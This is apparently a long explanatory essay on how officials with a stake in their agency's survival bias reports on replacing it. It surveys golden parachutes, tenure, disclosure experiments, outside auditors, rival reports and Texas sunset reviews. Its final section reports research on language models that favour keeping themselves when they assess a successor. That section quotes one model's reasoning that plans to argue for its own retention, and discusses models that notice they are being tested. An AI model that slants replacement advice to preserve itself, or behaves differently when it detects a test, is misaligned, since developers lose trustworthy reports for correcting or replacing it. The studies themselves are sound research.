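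The moral hazard objection to golden parachutes is that, although they are supposed to stop executives from rejecting good offers, an executive with a large enough parachute may accept a bad one. The danger is greater when the money comes from the buyer. When Procter & Gamble bought Gillette in 2005, it offered James Kilts, Gillette's chief executive and main negotiator, about $23 million on top of his parachute, according to *CEO Side Payments in Mergers and Acquisitions*.

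Drexel University's *Merger Bonuses Important to Protecting Shareholder Wealth of Acquired Companies* describes later work in which Fich found that buyers paid less when the target's chief executive received a bonus, but also gained less from combining the two firms. The low price therefore doesn't prove that shareholders got a bad bargain. The bonus may have made possible some deals that were worth doing but had little profit to share. In 1988 the economist Michael Jensen suggested tying the executive's golden parachute to what shareholders earn from the sale, as a safeguard.

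Bebchuk and colleagues also found that companies that adopted parachutes had unusually poor share returns around the time of adoption and afterwards, even counting the premiums from later takeovers. Executives who no longer fear a takeover may run the company less carefully, or may sell it for less than they privately know it is worth. But these companies' shares had been losing value before they adopted parachutes, so poor performance may have led to the parachutes rather than resulted from them. Bebchuk and colleagues stress that the result is an average, and that some kinds of parachute may still benefit shareholders.

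### Protection without payment

Universities have a related problem when they hire. Only specialists can judge who is the best young physicist, and they already have the jobs. In *Incentives in Academics*, Carmichael (1988) argues that a university must give its academics tenure, a permanent post, if it wants them to choose the best candidates. Otherwise, he wrote, "hiring the best would mean firing yourself" (quoted in the Canadian magazine *Policy Options*). The Volokh Conspiracy's *Tenure and Faculty Self-Selection* (2010) calls this the most persuasive argument for tenure.

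*Tenure and Faculty Self-Selection Reconsidered* (2010), a reply on the same legal blog, accepts that academics need some security but argues that guaranteed contracts of about ten years would provide most of it. It adds that departments have their own reasons to avoid hiring incompetent people. A critic in *Policy Options* finds Carmichael's argument unconvincing.

Tenure lets a professor assess job candidates without risking her own job, so she keeps her post even if she recommends a brilliant one. But when money runs short, universities eliminate whole departments, which also fits Carmichael's analysis. If the university asked the professor whether to close her department, tenure might not protect her, and she would have as much reason to mislead as the taxi officials have.

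### What could a minister offer?

Most officials earn a fairly fixed salary, so the minister's position is closer to the first example than to the one with a bonus. Her task is easier than the board's because she only needs an honest report. Suppose the director dislikes lying enough to give up £10,000 to avoid it, and values her job at £100,000. The director will lie to keep her job if severance pay is below £90,000, and lie to get the payment if it is above £110,000. Between those amounts, she will tell the truth. The more she dislikes lying, the wider this range is, and the less precisely the minister has to set the severance pay.

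Severance pay has to be offered before the assessors report. Congress set aside severance money for the Interstate Commerce Commission's staff in the agency's last budget, about a year after the commission had finished its study, too late to make the study more candid. The payment formula also matters. The bill to abolish the Philippine commission tied payments to length of service, so a twelve-year veteran would have received two years' pay and a newly appointed chairman almost nothing.

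Guaranteeing officials another government job at the same salary avoids the need to guess the right sum, but it is expensive. If closing the agency saves money mainly because the contractor needs fewer people, the minister loses much of the saving for as long as she keeps paying everyone. A guarantee of a few years would cost less and might be enough for officials who expect to find other work or retire.

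Giving staff first refusal on the contractor's jobs costs the government less but protects people unevenly. If the contractor needs 60 of the agency's 100 staff, 40 still lose their jobs. The experienced managers who would write the report are probably among the 60, while the people who supply their figures may not be. First refusal can also create a new bias, because officials who want to work for a particular contractor have a reason to favour its bid. Denying first refusal to staff who shape the competition, as the draft A-76 rules did, removes this bias but gives those officials more to lose if a contractor wins.

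None of these measures does much to make an official report truthfully if she cares about the agency itself, as many of the British chairs seemed to. Suppose two officials each value their jobs at £50,000, but one would also give up £200,000 to keep the agency open. Severance pay of £250,000 would make her neutral but give her colleague a large reason to recommend closure. The minister could match the payment to each official only if she knew how much each cared about the agency, and both would have reason to exaggerate.

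The minister might do better to promise that someone will continue the work, which was the main concern of the tribunals council's chair. If she promised that taxi licensing would continue, the officials might be more candid about whether the contractor should take it over. The promise would not help her find out whether taxis need licences at all, because she would already have committed to keeping them.

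## Do disclosure, outside reviewers, rival reports and expiry dates work?

The minister can also leave the officials' stake as it is and change how she gets her information. She could require them to declare what they stand to lose, hire an outsider to write the report, or hear the agency and the contractor argue against each other. She could also give the agency an expiry date, so that someone has to make the case for renewing it.

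### Disclosure

Disclosure is supposed to work by warning the listener to discount the advice. This works only if the listener knows roughly how far the adviser's stake has shifted the advice and corrects for it, and if the warning does not make the advice worse.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment, which used 147 students and six jars of coins worth $18.16 on average. Students acting as advisers examined each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. The others saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read one adviser's suggestion, and made an estimate. They always earned more for accurate estimates.

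One group of advisers also earned more when the listener was accurate. The other advisers earned more when the listener guessed too high. In half of these cases, the listener saw a note about this incentive in large bold type under the suggestion.

| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
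| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Listener's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of listener's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Listener's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' average suggestion by $4. Listeners moved less than $2.50 further from the advice, a change that could have been due to chance. Their errors grew significantly. They also earned less and the advisers earned more, though the evidence for both changes is borderline.

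Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. An adviser who expects the listener to discount a suggestion may inflate it to compensate. An adviser may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which Cain and colleagues call *moral licensing*.

Almost everyone undervalued the jars, which made them a poor test of the listeners. Inflated advice was therefore sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice, and a listener who sensibly discounted the inflated advice could end up with a worse estimate. The average estimate under disclosure, $18.14, was almost exactly right, even though the individual estimates were less accurate than in the other groups.

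A second experiment in Cain's dissertation avoided this problem by having 261 people estimate the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each listener kept the same adviser for all four rounds, so an adviser could gain or lose credibility. Advisers with a conflict wrote out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Conflicted advisers suggested $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 with it, while advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,500 either way. This time listeners discounted conflicted advice significantly more after a disclosure, but Cain reports that disclosure affected earnings much as it had with the coins.

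People have trouble ignoring a number even when they know someone chose it to mislead them. Cain and Moore asked 112 students questions such as how many people lived in the United States, then 281 million. They showed some students a suggested answer that was 50% too high and others one that was 50% too low. Warning the students that the suggestion came from someone who wanted a high or low answer did not significantly change their responses.

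### When disclosure helps

Later experiments found that disclosure can also improve advice. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews three. Koch and Schmidt found less bias when listeners learned how good earlier advice had been and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found less bias when listeners could have bad advisers punished. Sah found less bias when advisers were reminded of a professional norm of putting clients first.

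Cain and Banker reply that the advisers in these experiments often told identifiable lies. Koch and Schmidt, for example, told advisers that the true value lay within a narrow range, and many advisers suggested values outside it. Once the listener saw the answer, the adviser had no excuse. In Church and Kuang's experiment, a listener who asked for a punishment could be sure a bad adviser would receive it. Real advisers usually have a defence, and many of them sincerely believe what they say.

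Cain was defending his own earlier result, so he also had a stake in the argument, but the distinction is useful to the taxi minister. If the agency claims to have issued 40,000 licences last year, she can check, and officials who have declared their interest will look especially bad if the number is false. If they claim that a handover would cause two years of disruption, she can't show that they didn't believe it. Disclosure will probably be least effective for predictions like this, which are also the most important to her decision.

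Knowing about a conflict can also put pressure on the person being advised. *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, reports six experiments in which disclosure could reduce people's trust in advice but make them feel more obliged to follow it, because they now knew the adviser would benefit. Cain and Banker note that this pressure falls when people can reject the advice privately. A minister who has just heard officials describe what closure would do to their families might do well to decide on another day, without them in the room.

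The wording of a disclosure also affects how much readers trust the advice. *Disclosures About Disclosures* describes an experiment in which an insurance agent recommended a policy by email. Readers discounted the recommendation when he disclosed that the policy paid him a higher commission, and discounted it further when he added that the law required the disclosure. Volunteering the information seems to make an adviser look honest, so an agency that voluntarily discloses its own conflict of interest may gain more trust than it deserves.

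Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, which reports another coin-jar experiment, studied advisers who had reputations to protect. It concludes that mandatory disclosure can worsen advice and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. An agency advising on its own abolition has no competitors and may never advise anyone again.

The minister already knows that the officials would lose their jobs, so declaring that interest gives her no new information. Disclosure is more useful for a stake she doesn't know about, such as the contractor's promise to hire the staff at higher pay, which could change her decision. Even then, she would have to judge correctly how much to discount the advice. The full title of Sah (2023), *The paradox of disclosure*, calls for policies that resolve conflicts of interest instead of merely revealing them.

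### Outside reviewers

An agency that chooses its own outside reviewer can get a favourable report without anyone lying, even if the reviewer will keep her job whatever the minister decides. Suppose the agency ought to close, and each of five honest consultancies has an independent 30% chance of mistakenly concluding that it should stay. The chance that at least one would make that mistake is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If officials can guess which way each firm leans, they can hire one that leans their way, and the minister will receive an honest but mistaken report from people with no stake in the agency.

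Paying the reviewer gives the agency further influence. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, failed to correct or expose profits overstated by hundreds of millions of dollars before Enron collapsed in 2001. Cain points out that by 2000 many accounting firms earned more from consulting than from auditing, and often did both for the same client. An auditor who challenged a client's accounts could lose the more profitable consulting work.

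The best evidence on how to fix this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to submit yearly pollution audits by private auditors, whom the plants chose and paid. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change the system for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants. For two years:

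- The researchers assigned auditors to these plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Other technicians re-measured a random sample of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates in the air, when 59% actually did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. The reforms made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The plants then reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

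Some firms audited plants under both systems at once, and reported more honestly on those in the new one. The difference is therefore unlikely to come from incompetence under the old system, or from the new one attracting better auditors. It is harder to tell from the experiment which change mattered, because the plants received all of them together. A minister who copied only the random assignment of auditors might see much less improvement.

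The Gujarat system also had the advantage that someone could return to the chimney and measure again. The minister could have a second team re-count waiting times or re-examine the agency's accounts, but nobody can measure how well a contractor would have run licensing. Random re-checks would therefore protect the factual parts of a report on replacement, but she would still have to judge the forecast.

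An independent reviewer would still depend on the agency's cost figures unless the government gave the reviewer access to the original records and enough time to examine them.

### Rival reports

The minister might prefer two biased reports to one neutral one. If the agency and the contractor both submit evidence, each has a reason to point out what the other leaves out.

In an earlier example, there were ten equally likely situations, and keeping the agency was right in three. The officials saved it 60% of the time by proving only that the true situation was one of six, which included those three and three in which the agency should have been replaced. Suppose the contractor also knows the true situation and can prove it. He wants the work, so he will prove it whenever the agency should be replaced. If the officials make their vague statement and he proves nothing, the minister knows that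 keeping the agency is right. She decides correctly every time, without having to work out how biased anyone is.

This protection disappears if the contractor has proof only half the time. The officials can then be vaguer and say that the true situation is one of nine: the three good ones and six of the seven bad ones. The contractor proves them wrong in half of those six. When he is silent, the good situations and the remaining bad ones are equally likely, so the minister keeps the agency. It survives 60% of the time and she is right 70% of the time, the same as without the contractor. She could still protect herself by refusing to accept vague statements, but she could have done that without him.

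If neither side can prove anything, two letters are no better than one. The agency will always ask to be kept and the contractor will always ask for the contract. Two experts can do more when their interests partly overlap with the decision-maker's, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, extend that model to two fully informed experts who speak in turn. They find that:

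- If both experts lean the same way, the decision-maker gains nothing from consulting the second.
- If they lean in opposite directions, she always gains from consulting both, although one round of advice never reveals everything.
- If she lets opposed experts answer each other, she may learn the whole truth.

In the earlier example, a minister wanted to know how many staff to keep, and her officials always wanted ten too many. She could learn more by also asking the finance ministry, which wants too few, but she would learn nothing more from the officials' trade union if it always wanted twenty too many. The finance ministry would challenge an honest request as readily as an inflated one if it thought it could save money, so she shouldn't simply believe whoever speaks last. This is one reason to let the officials reply.

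Opponents can also share an interest. The agency and the contractor disagree about who should do taxi licensing, but both need it to continue, so neither is likely to tell the minister that the city no longer needs it. She would have to ask someone else, such as passengers or people who can't get a licence. The Interstate Commerce Commission and many of the companies it regulated had a similar shared interest.

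### Why pay advocates?

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, give another reason to use two partisans. A single investigator may have too little incentive to look at both sides. Suppose the minister can guarantee the agency's future, hire the contractor or leave things as they are. If she receives good evidence for only one side, she acts on it. If she receives evidence for both or neither, she leaves things as they are. A search on either side succeeds 40% of the time and costs the searcher £10,000 in effort. She can't observe how hard anyone searches, so she bases pay on her decision.

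An advocate whose opponent also searches wins 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the time. He will search only if the fee for winning is at least £10,000 / 0.24, or about £41,700. At that fee, the two advocates together cost her £20,000 on average.

Now suppose she hires one investigator and pays him whenever his evidence leads her to make a change. If he searches on only one side, he earns the fee 40% of the time. If he searches on both, he earns it 48% of the time, because finding evidence for both sides leads to no change. The second search adds only 8 percentage points, so the fee has to be £10,000 / 0.08 = £125,000. On average that costs her 0.48 × £125,000 = £60,000, three times as much as the advocates. If each search succeeded half the time or more, no fee would make him do both. And if he did find evidence for both sides, he would be tempted to hide one side's to earn the fee.

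If the decision-maker could judge the quality of the evidence directly, she could pay for quality and the problem would disappear. Advocates who are paid to win will conceal whatever hurts their side, so the system depends on their opponents being able to find it.

The agency will argue for itself without a fee, so the minister's task is to make sure that somebody capable argues against it. A large agency will probably produce a longer report than a small contractor, and the contractor won't know what is in the agency's files unless the minister opens them. Contractors also tend to spend money on a bid only if they think they can win.

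### Expiry dates

An agency with an expiry date closes unless the legislature votes to renew it. This helps with the conflict of interest because the agency cannot survive just by making the question of whether to replace it too difficult to settle. Someone will also examine each of these agencies on a schedule, whether or not a minister has decided to attack it.

Texas has done this since 1977, and normally renews an agency for 12 years at a time. According to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025), a review has several stages:

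1. The agency submits a self-evaluation report. It describes its work, provides performance data and suggests possible changes.
2. The commission's staff check the report, consult the state auditor and other financial officials, and take comments from the public, which they keep confidential from the agency.
3. The staff publish their own report, with recommendations.
4. The agency responds at a public hearing. The commission, which consists of ten legislators and two members of the public, then votes on what to recommend.
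5. The legislature passes a bill to renew the agency, or lets it expire. An expired agency has up to a year to close down.

The agency therefore supplies its expertise while other people write the assessment, much as GAO wanted in the A-76 competitions. The staff can also learn what the agency left out from confidential comments, which the agency's own employees can presumably submit. The law requires the staff to ask whether a less restrictive method could do the job, a question that both an agency and its would-be successor have reason to avoid. The law also bars people with close ties to the agencies under review from serving as the commission's public members.

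The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission counts 603 reviews of agencies and programmes up to 2025. Texas abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright (about 7% of reviews) and merged or transferred another 54 (about 9%). Some agencies have been through several reviews, so the share of agencies that Texas eventually abolished must be higher than 7%.

Other counts differ. Congressman Kevin Brady, a former Texas legislator, told a congressional hearing in 2002 that the process had already eliminated 44 agencies, according to the House Committee on Government Reform's *Reforming Government* (2003). The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, counts 78, of which only 37 closed completely. As in the studies of agency deaths, the totals depend largely on whether they include transfers.

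The reviews may be effective even though they abolish few agencies. Most agencies may deserve to continue, and the legislature has passed 80% of the commission's proposed changes to the law since 2001. Brady also testified that agencies become much more responsive in the years before their expiry date. The numbers don't show whether that is a real improvement or the kind of tidying up that Britain's equality commission did when it learned of its review.

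The Texas Lottery Commission shows how an agency can expire while its work goes on. Reviewers found that its commissioners had often been passive and that it had no clear vision for its future. In 2025 the legislature declined to pass a bill renewing it, and the state moved the lottery to the Department of Licensing and Regulation, with a new expiry date in 2029. A review a few years earlier had found that department overstretched because the state had been sending it new or troubled programmes for decades. A review of the incumbent should therefore also cover the successor.

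The commission has its own conflict of interest when it reports its results. It estimates that it has produced $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue since 1985, or $17 for every dollar the state spent on it. Legislators who believe this are unlikely to abolish it. In 2002 Brady put the return at about $42 for every dollar. In the latest round, the commission expected net savings of $135 million over five years, all from the prison department, where reviewers predicted that placing inmates in rehabilitation programmes faster would save money. These forecasts justify the work of the people who made them, so an outside auditor should check them later.

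### Why some states stopped

The Sunset Advisory Commission reported in 1983 that more than half the states had passed sunset laws since 1976. In *Sunset*, Kearney (1990) surveyed the states' experience and found that about a third of the 36 states that had adopted such laws had since repealed or suspended them. Legislators complained that reviews took a lot of time and money and closed few agencies.

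This shows that many legislatures found the practice hard to sustain, but it is weaker evidence about whether reviews improved decisions. The states that gave up may have had the smallest review staffs or the least interest in using the results.

Expiry dates also give lobbyists an opportunity, because legislators have to renew an agency that does essential work, and a clause attached to the renewal bill has a good chance of becoming law. The Texas Public Policy Foundation argues that interest groups have used this to enlarge government, and recommends ending automatic expiry so that the commission can concentrate on finding things to abolish. The foundation wants a smaller government and may see growth where others see improvement, but the incentive it describes is real. However, ending automatic expiry would also remove an agency's need to justify itself.

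### Base closures and federal proposals

The US Congress faced a similar problem with military bases. Many members agreed that the country had too many, but each would fight to keep bases in their own district or state, and could trade votes with colleagues who wanted to do the same. In the rounds that began in 1991, the Defense Department proposed a list of closures and an independent commission revised it. The president then had to accept or reject the list as a whole. If he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress voted to block all of them.

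If Congress votes on a whole list that would close bases in 30 districts, the other 405 members of the House can support it without hurting their own voters, and the 30 affected members can't bargain for exceptions. But Congress also can't correct a single bad choice, and the method still relies on the incumbent's figures. GAO reported in 2012 that the one-time cost of the 2005 round had risen from the expected $21 billion to about $35 billion.

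Supporters wanted to apply these methods to the whole federal government. The Federal Sunset Act of 2001 would have created a 12-member commission, mostly members of Congress, to review every agency. An agency would have closed within about a year of its review unless Congress renewed it. At the 2002 hearing, Danny Davis, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, cited a 1998 Justice Department opinion that such a commission would be unconstitutional because 12 people could in effect abolish agencies that Congress had created by law. Dave Weldon, the subcommittee's chairman and a supporter of the bill, believed that revisions could solve the problem.

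Weldon also told the House Committee on Government Reform that Congress was spending $91 billion a year on 131 programmes whose authorisation had expired. He used this to argue for sunset reviews, but it also suggests how they could fail, since an expiry date has little force if the legislature keeps funding a programme after that date. The Renegotiation Board survived this way for more than two years after its authority lapsed.

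A later proposal borrowed more from the base closures. The Congressional Research Service's *Proposals for a Commission on the Accountability and Review of Federal Agencies* (2005) describes bills for a commission to identify duplicative, wasteful, inefficient, outdated, irrelevant or failed programmes. Congress would have voted on its recommendations quickly and without amendments. Unlike a base-closure list, the recommendations would have taken effect only if Congress approved them, so opponents could have blocked them by defeating one bill.

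The House version covered only about a fifth of the federal budget, since it excluded defence and benefits such as pensions, and it let the president appoint all 12 members of the commission. The president's budget office also wanted the commission to use the office's programme ratings. The administration would then have chosen the members and written much of the evidence on programmes it might want to cut, which is a poor way to remove bias. The Senate version shared the appointments with Congress and covered the whole executive branch, but Congress enacted neither version.

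### What the remedies cost

Disclosure costs almost no money, but it can make people distrust good advice. In *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, Sah and Feiler (2020) ran six experiments with 1,766 people and found that disclosure reduced trust in advisers who had a conflict of interest but still gave good advice. They call this the "disclosure penalty". If the taxi agency is better than the contractor, a prominent warning about its officials' motives could lead the minister to ignore a correct recommendation. Ignoring good advice does the most harm when nobody else knows enough to replace it.

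Outside reviewers have to be paid, and the agency's staff have to spend time teaching them how licensing works before they can judge it. In Gujarat, auditors were easy to swap because each audit covered a few standard measurements. But a reviewer with no previous connection to taxi licensing may need months to understand the accounts, and may still miss something that an experienced official would notice immediately. Re-checks add to the expense, though checking a small random sample may be enough to discourage false figures.

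With rival reports, the minister pays for some of the work twice. They also take more of her own time, because two partisans will send her a lot of conflicting detail and neither will tell her which parts matter. Letting them answer each other improves the information but makes the process longer. If the contractor needs access to the agency's records, she may have to protect drivers' personal data and prevent the contractor from gaining an advantage over other bidders.

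Sunset reviews are slow. Texas agencies whose reviews began in September 2025 will not know the legislature's decision until the first half of 2027, and good staff may leave while they wait. The direct cost is small. A total return of $1.1 billion, at $17 per dollar spent, implies that Texas has spent roughly $65 million on the commission in four decades. That excludes the time agencies spend on self-evaluations, which they must complete on schedule even when nobody doubts that they should continue. A minister with a specific proposal from a contractor would get an answer sooner, and probably for less, by commissioning one independent review of it.

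## Do AI systems favour themselves when they assess their replacement or oversight?

An AI developer can try the role swap that was impossible with the taxi officials, using just a *language model*, an AI system trained on text to answer questions and carry out tasks in words. The developer can tell the model that it is the system in use and ask whether a better one should replace it. In a new conversation, the developer can tell the same model that it is the proposed successor and ask again with identical figures.

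Researchers have used this method to study advice on replacement. Evidence on oversight, meaning the checks that people or other systems make on an AI system's work, is scarcer and less direct. It mostly concerns models that grade their own answers or review their own actions when nobody is proposing to replace them.

### One model in two roles

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, put 23 models through 1,000 scenarios. Each scenario gave two AI systems' scores on three to five standard tests of skills such as coding or medical knowledge. The successor always had the higher average, by up to five percentage points. Each model judged every scenario once as the incumbent and once as the successor, which allows four outcomes:

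- The model recommends the switch in both roles.
- The model recommends keeping the incumbent in both roles.
- The model keeps itself as the incumbent, but recommends the switch as the successor.
- The model gives itself up as the incumbent, but recommends against the switch as the successor.

The *self-preservation rate* is the share of scenarios with the third outcome. The first two outcomes are consistent, and neither counts against the model, because the scenario doesn't determine how big an improvement would justify switching.

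The rates ranged from 3.5% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of xAI's Grok 4 Fast. Thirteen of the 23 models scored above 40%. Newer models did not always score lower. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 20.3% and its successor, GPT-5.2, scored 61.3%.

In one scenario, the successor led by nearly nine points on one test, five on another and one on the third. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, in the role of the incumbent, recommended keeping itself, partly because the successor might fit less well with the company's safety and audit arrangements, which were not part of the scenario. The same model recommended the switch when it was given the role of the successor. The British agencies that acted as technical experts also objected on practical grounds, but they had direct knowledge of their own work.

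A model that answered at random would have a self-preservation rate of 25%, so a fairly low rate doesn't prove that a model weighed the evidence. Random answers would also produce the fourth outcome 25% of the time, which makes the full set of outcomes more informative than the rate alone. Migliarini and colleagues give it for six models, including these four:

| Model | Switch in both roles | Keep in both roles | Favours itself in both roles | Opposes itself in both roles |
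|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 22.8% | 0.2% | 77.0% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 41.4% | 2.9% | 54.8% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 63.3% | 2.5% | 33.2% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.3% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 23.7% |

Migliarini and colleagues describe the fourth outcome as extremely rare and probably due to confusion. That fits the first three models but not Claude Sonnet 4.5. It recommended keeping the incumbent in 10% of scenarios (6.3% + 3.7%) when it was the incumbent, and in 30% (6.3% + 23.7%) when it was the successor. Its role therefore seems to have shifted its advice by 20 percentage points against the system it was assigned to be. A separate regression in the paper found no statistically significant overall effect of role for this model. It is therefore unclear how seriously to take the reversal, but a measure that counts only self-serving changes would not detect it.

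### Close decisions

The self-preservation rate was highest when the successor was less than two points better, as it was in about half the scenarios. Either recommendation is defensible when the improvement is that small, because a model in the incumbent's role can cite the cost of switching, while one in the successor's role can call that cost negligible. As the gap widened, more of the models gave the same answer in both roles.

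The rate therefore depends heavily on which scenarios the researchers chose. Suppose a model recommends replacement only for an improvement of at least three points when it is the incumbent, but recommends it for one point when it is the successor. It will contradict itself whenever the gap is between one and three points. If the gaps are spread evenly from zero to five points, its rate is 2/5 = 40%. If they are spread evenly from zero to ten, its rate is 20%, although the model is equally biased. So the rates are better for comparing models on the same scenarios than for predicting how often a model would mislead its developer.

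To see which role distorted the advice, Migliarini and colleagues also gave some models the same figures as outside evaluators. When the gap between the incumbent and the successor was small, these neutral models often recommended keeping the incumbent too, so some of the reluctance to switch was ordinary caution. As the gap grew, they switched to recommending the successor well before models in the incumbent's role did.

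Across all scenarios, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-Instruct agreed with its neutral version about 86% of the time as the successor, but only 32% as the incumbent. For gpt-oss-20b, the figures were 81% and 51%. In these models, most of the distortion came from the incumbent's resistance. The neutral version could still be wrong, because it also had to guess what switching would cost.

The bias also persisted when there was a more serious reason to switch. In another version of the test, the two systems were equally capable, but the incumbent more often produced malicious or insecure code. Six models showed the bias at rates between 31% and 78%. The rate was higher than in the original test for three of them and lower for the other three.

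### Longer reasoning and different wording

Some models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and more reasoning usually lowered the rate. For gpt-oss-20b, the rate was 69.8% with little reasoning, 54.8% with a medium amount and 37.9% with a lot. For Qwen3-8B, it was 85.6% with reasoning turned off and 41.6% with it on.

The effect of reasoning was less clear between different models. GPT-5.2 reasoned before answering and scored 61.3%, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did not and scored 26.7%. Models can also use reasoning to defend the incumbent. In one example, a model noted that the successor was better on all four tests, then wrote: "I should mention stability, interpretability, and integration costs to argue for retention."

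Migliarini and colleagues also tried adding a sentence or two to the instructions. The table gives the self-preservation rate for three models:

| Added instruction | Qwen3-30B-Instruct | Qwen3-30B-Thinking | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 33.2% | 54.8% |
| A competing model is answering the same question | 81.4% | 38.9% | 60.2% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% | 36.5% |
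| Put the company's interests above your own | 48.3% | 27.4% | 38.2% |
| Willingly accept replacement by a superior model | 32.1% | 3.2% | 12.2% |

The results for Qwen3-30B-Thinking had a standard deviation of about 15 points between runs, so the smaller changes in its column could be due to chance.

Migliarini and colleagues conclude that models resist a break in their identity, but resist replacement less when the successor is a continuation of themselves, such as a fine-tuned version (the same model after some further training). If so, they resemble officials who accept a merger that keeps their team together.

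Ease of installation could also explain the result. A company can probably install a fine-tuned version of its existing system with less trouble than an unrelated one, so even a neutral assessor should require less improvement before switching to it. Models cast as the successor already recommended the switch nearly every time, so any fact that made switching more attractive would mostly change the answers of models cast as the incumbent, and the measured rate of self-favouring would fall. Running the neutral version with the same sentence would help to separate the two explanations.

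### A stake or a role?

A barrister who argues for whichever side hires her would have a self-preservation rate of 100%, even if she did not care who won. The models may similarly have treated their role as an instruction to argue for one side.

Some of the wording encouraged this. Two of the 12 descriptions of the incumbent told the model to speak as that system or in the first person, and none of the descriptions of the successor did. One question asked whether the company should "fight to retain" the incumbent. The prompts didn't make clear whether the model should be neutral or an advocate, the distinction GAO drew in the Lemoore case.

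The large effect of the added instructions also fits this explanation. The instruction to put the company first cut Qwen3-30B-Instruct's rate by 28 points, whereas officials do not stop caring about their jobs because someone tells them to put the public first. Migliarini and colleagues stress that the same model's rate was still 32.1% after an explicit instruction to accept replacement, which they take as a sign of something stronger than a failure to follow instructions. However, that instruction applied only to a "superior" model, and a model might not treat a successor as superior when it is only half a point ahead.

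The psychologists Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) tested the role-playing explanation in another way in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, running 72 experiments on eight models. In a word-association task, OpenAI's GPT-4o strongly favoured its own name over its rivals' names when the researchers used it through the public website. The preference vanished when they used a programming interface that didn't tell the model what it was. It returned when they told the model it was ChatGPT, and switched to the rival's name when they told the model it was Gemini or Claude.

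The same thing happened when the models gave advice. Lehr and colleagues posed as a hospital's representative and asked GPT-4o to rate the safety of a medical chatbot on a seven-point scale. When they told it that it was ChatGPT, it rated a GPT-powered chatbot at 4.77 and a Gemini-powered one at 4.61. When they told it that it was Gemini, it rated them at 4.57 and 5.12. These differences were statistically clear, though small, because the models' answers varied so little. Across the ratings of job candidates, security software and chatbots, the models significantly favoured the option linked to their assigned identity in 20 of 24 comparisons.

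Lehr and colleagues reasoned that a model that was only playing a part would stop if asked to play a neutral one. When they told the models to be neutral and unbiased, the chance of favouring the option linked to the assigned identity fell only from 65.6% to 64.9%. This makes simple obedience a less likely explanation, though "be unbiased" can be harder for a model to follow than "you are ChatGPT". The experiments also make a fixed attachment to the model's own survival unlikely, because a model would be unlikely to transfer such an attachment to a competitor after one sentence.

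A developer deciding only whether to trust a report can ignore the cause of the bias, because a report whose conclusions depend on the assessor's role is unreliable whatever the cause. The cause matters more for predicting what a model would do if it could prevent its replacement. A test in which a model only gives advice on invented figures is weak evidence about that.

### Models that notice the test

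Models may also answer differently because they recognise a test. Migliarini and colleagues searched the models' answers and written reasoning for phrases such as "this is a test" or "conflict of interest". Most models used them less than 1% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had a low self-preservation rate of about 13%, mentioned testing in 9.4% of its outputs and a conflict of interest or similar idea in 42.6%. It may have corrected for the conflict, or recognised the test and given the expected answer. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned such conflicts in about 10% of outputs but still had a self-preservation rate of around 50%.

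If models hide a bias when they detect a test, they should show it more often when they don't detect one. Migliarini and colleagues tried to stop two models from detecting the test by altering the internal activity associated with recognising an evaluation. The rate of bias barely changed in one model, from 56.7% to 56.2%, and fell in the other. This is some evidence that those two models were not concealing a bias, but the researchers could not use the method on Claude Haiku 4.5 or DeepSeek-R1, the models for which the question is most interesting.

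### Too willing to go

Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of 3.5% may not be evidence of impartial advice. When Migliarini and colleagues replaced the invented scores with published ones and told each model its real name, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the incumbent, accepted replacement in 51% to 100% of trials, depending on the rival. One rival was a version of GPT-5 that scored 68.6% on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with Claude's 83.4%.

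Migliarini and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's safety training may have overcorrected. A model that defers to any challenger has a self-preservation rate of zero, and so does one that weighs the evidence perfectly. But the developer learns nothing from the deferential model's recommendation, just as a government would learn nothing from officials who would recommend their own abolition whatever the facts.

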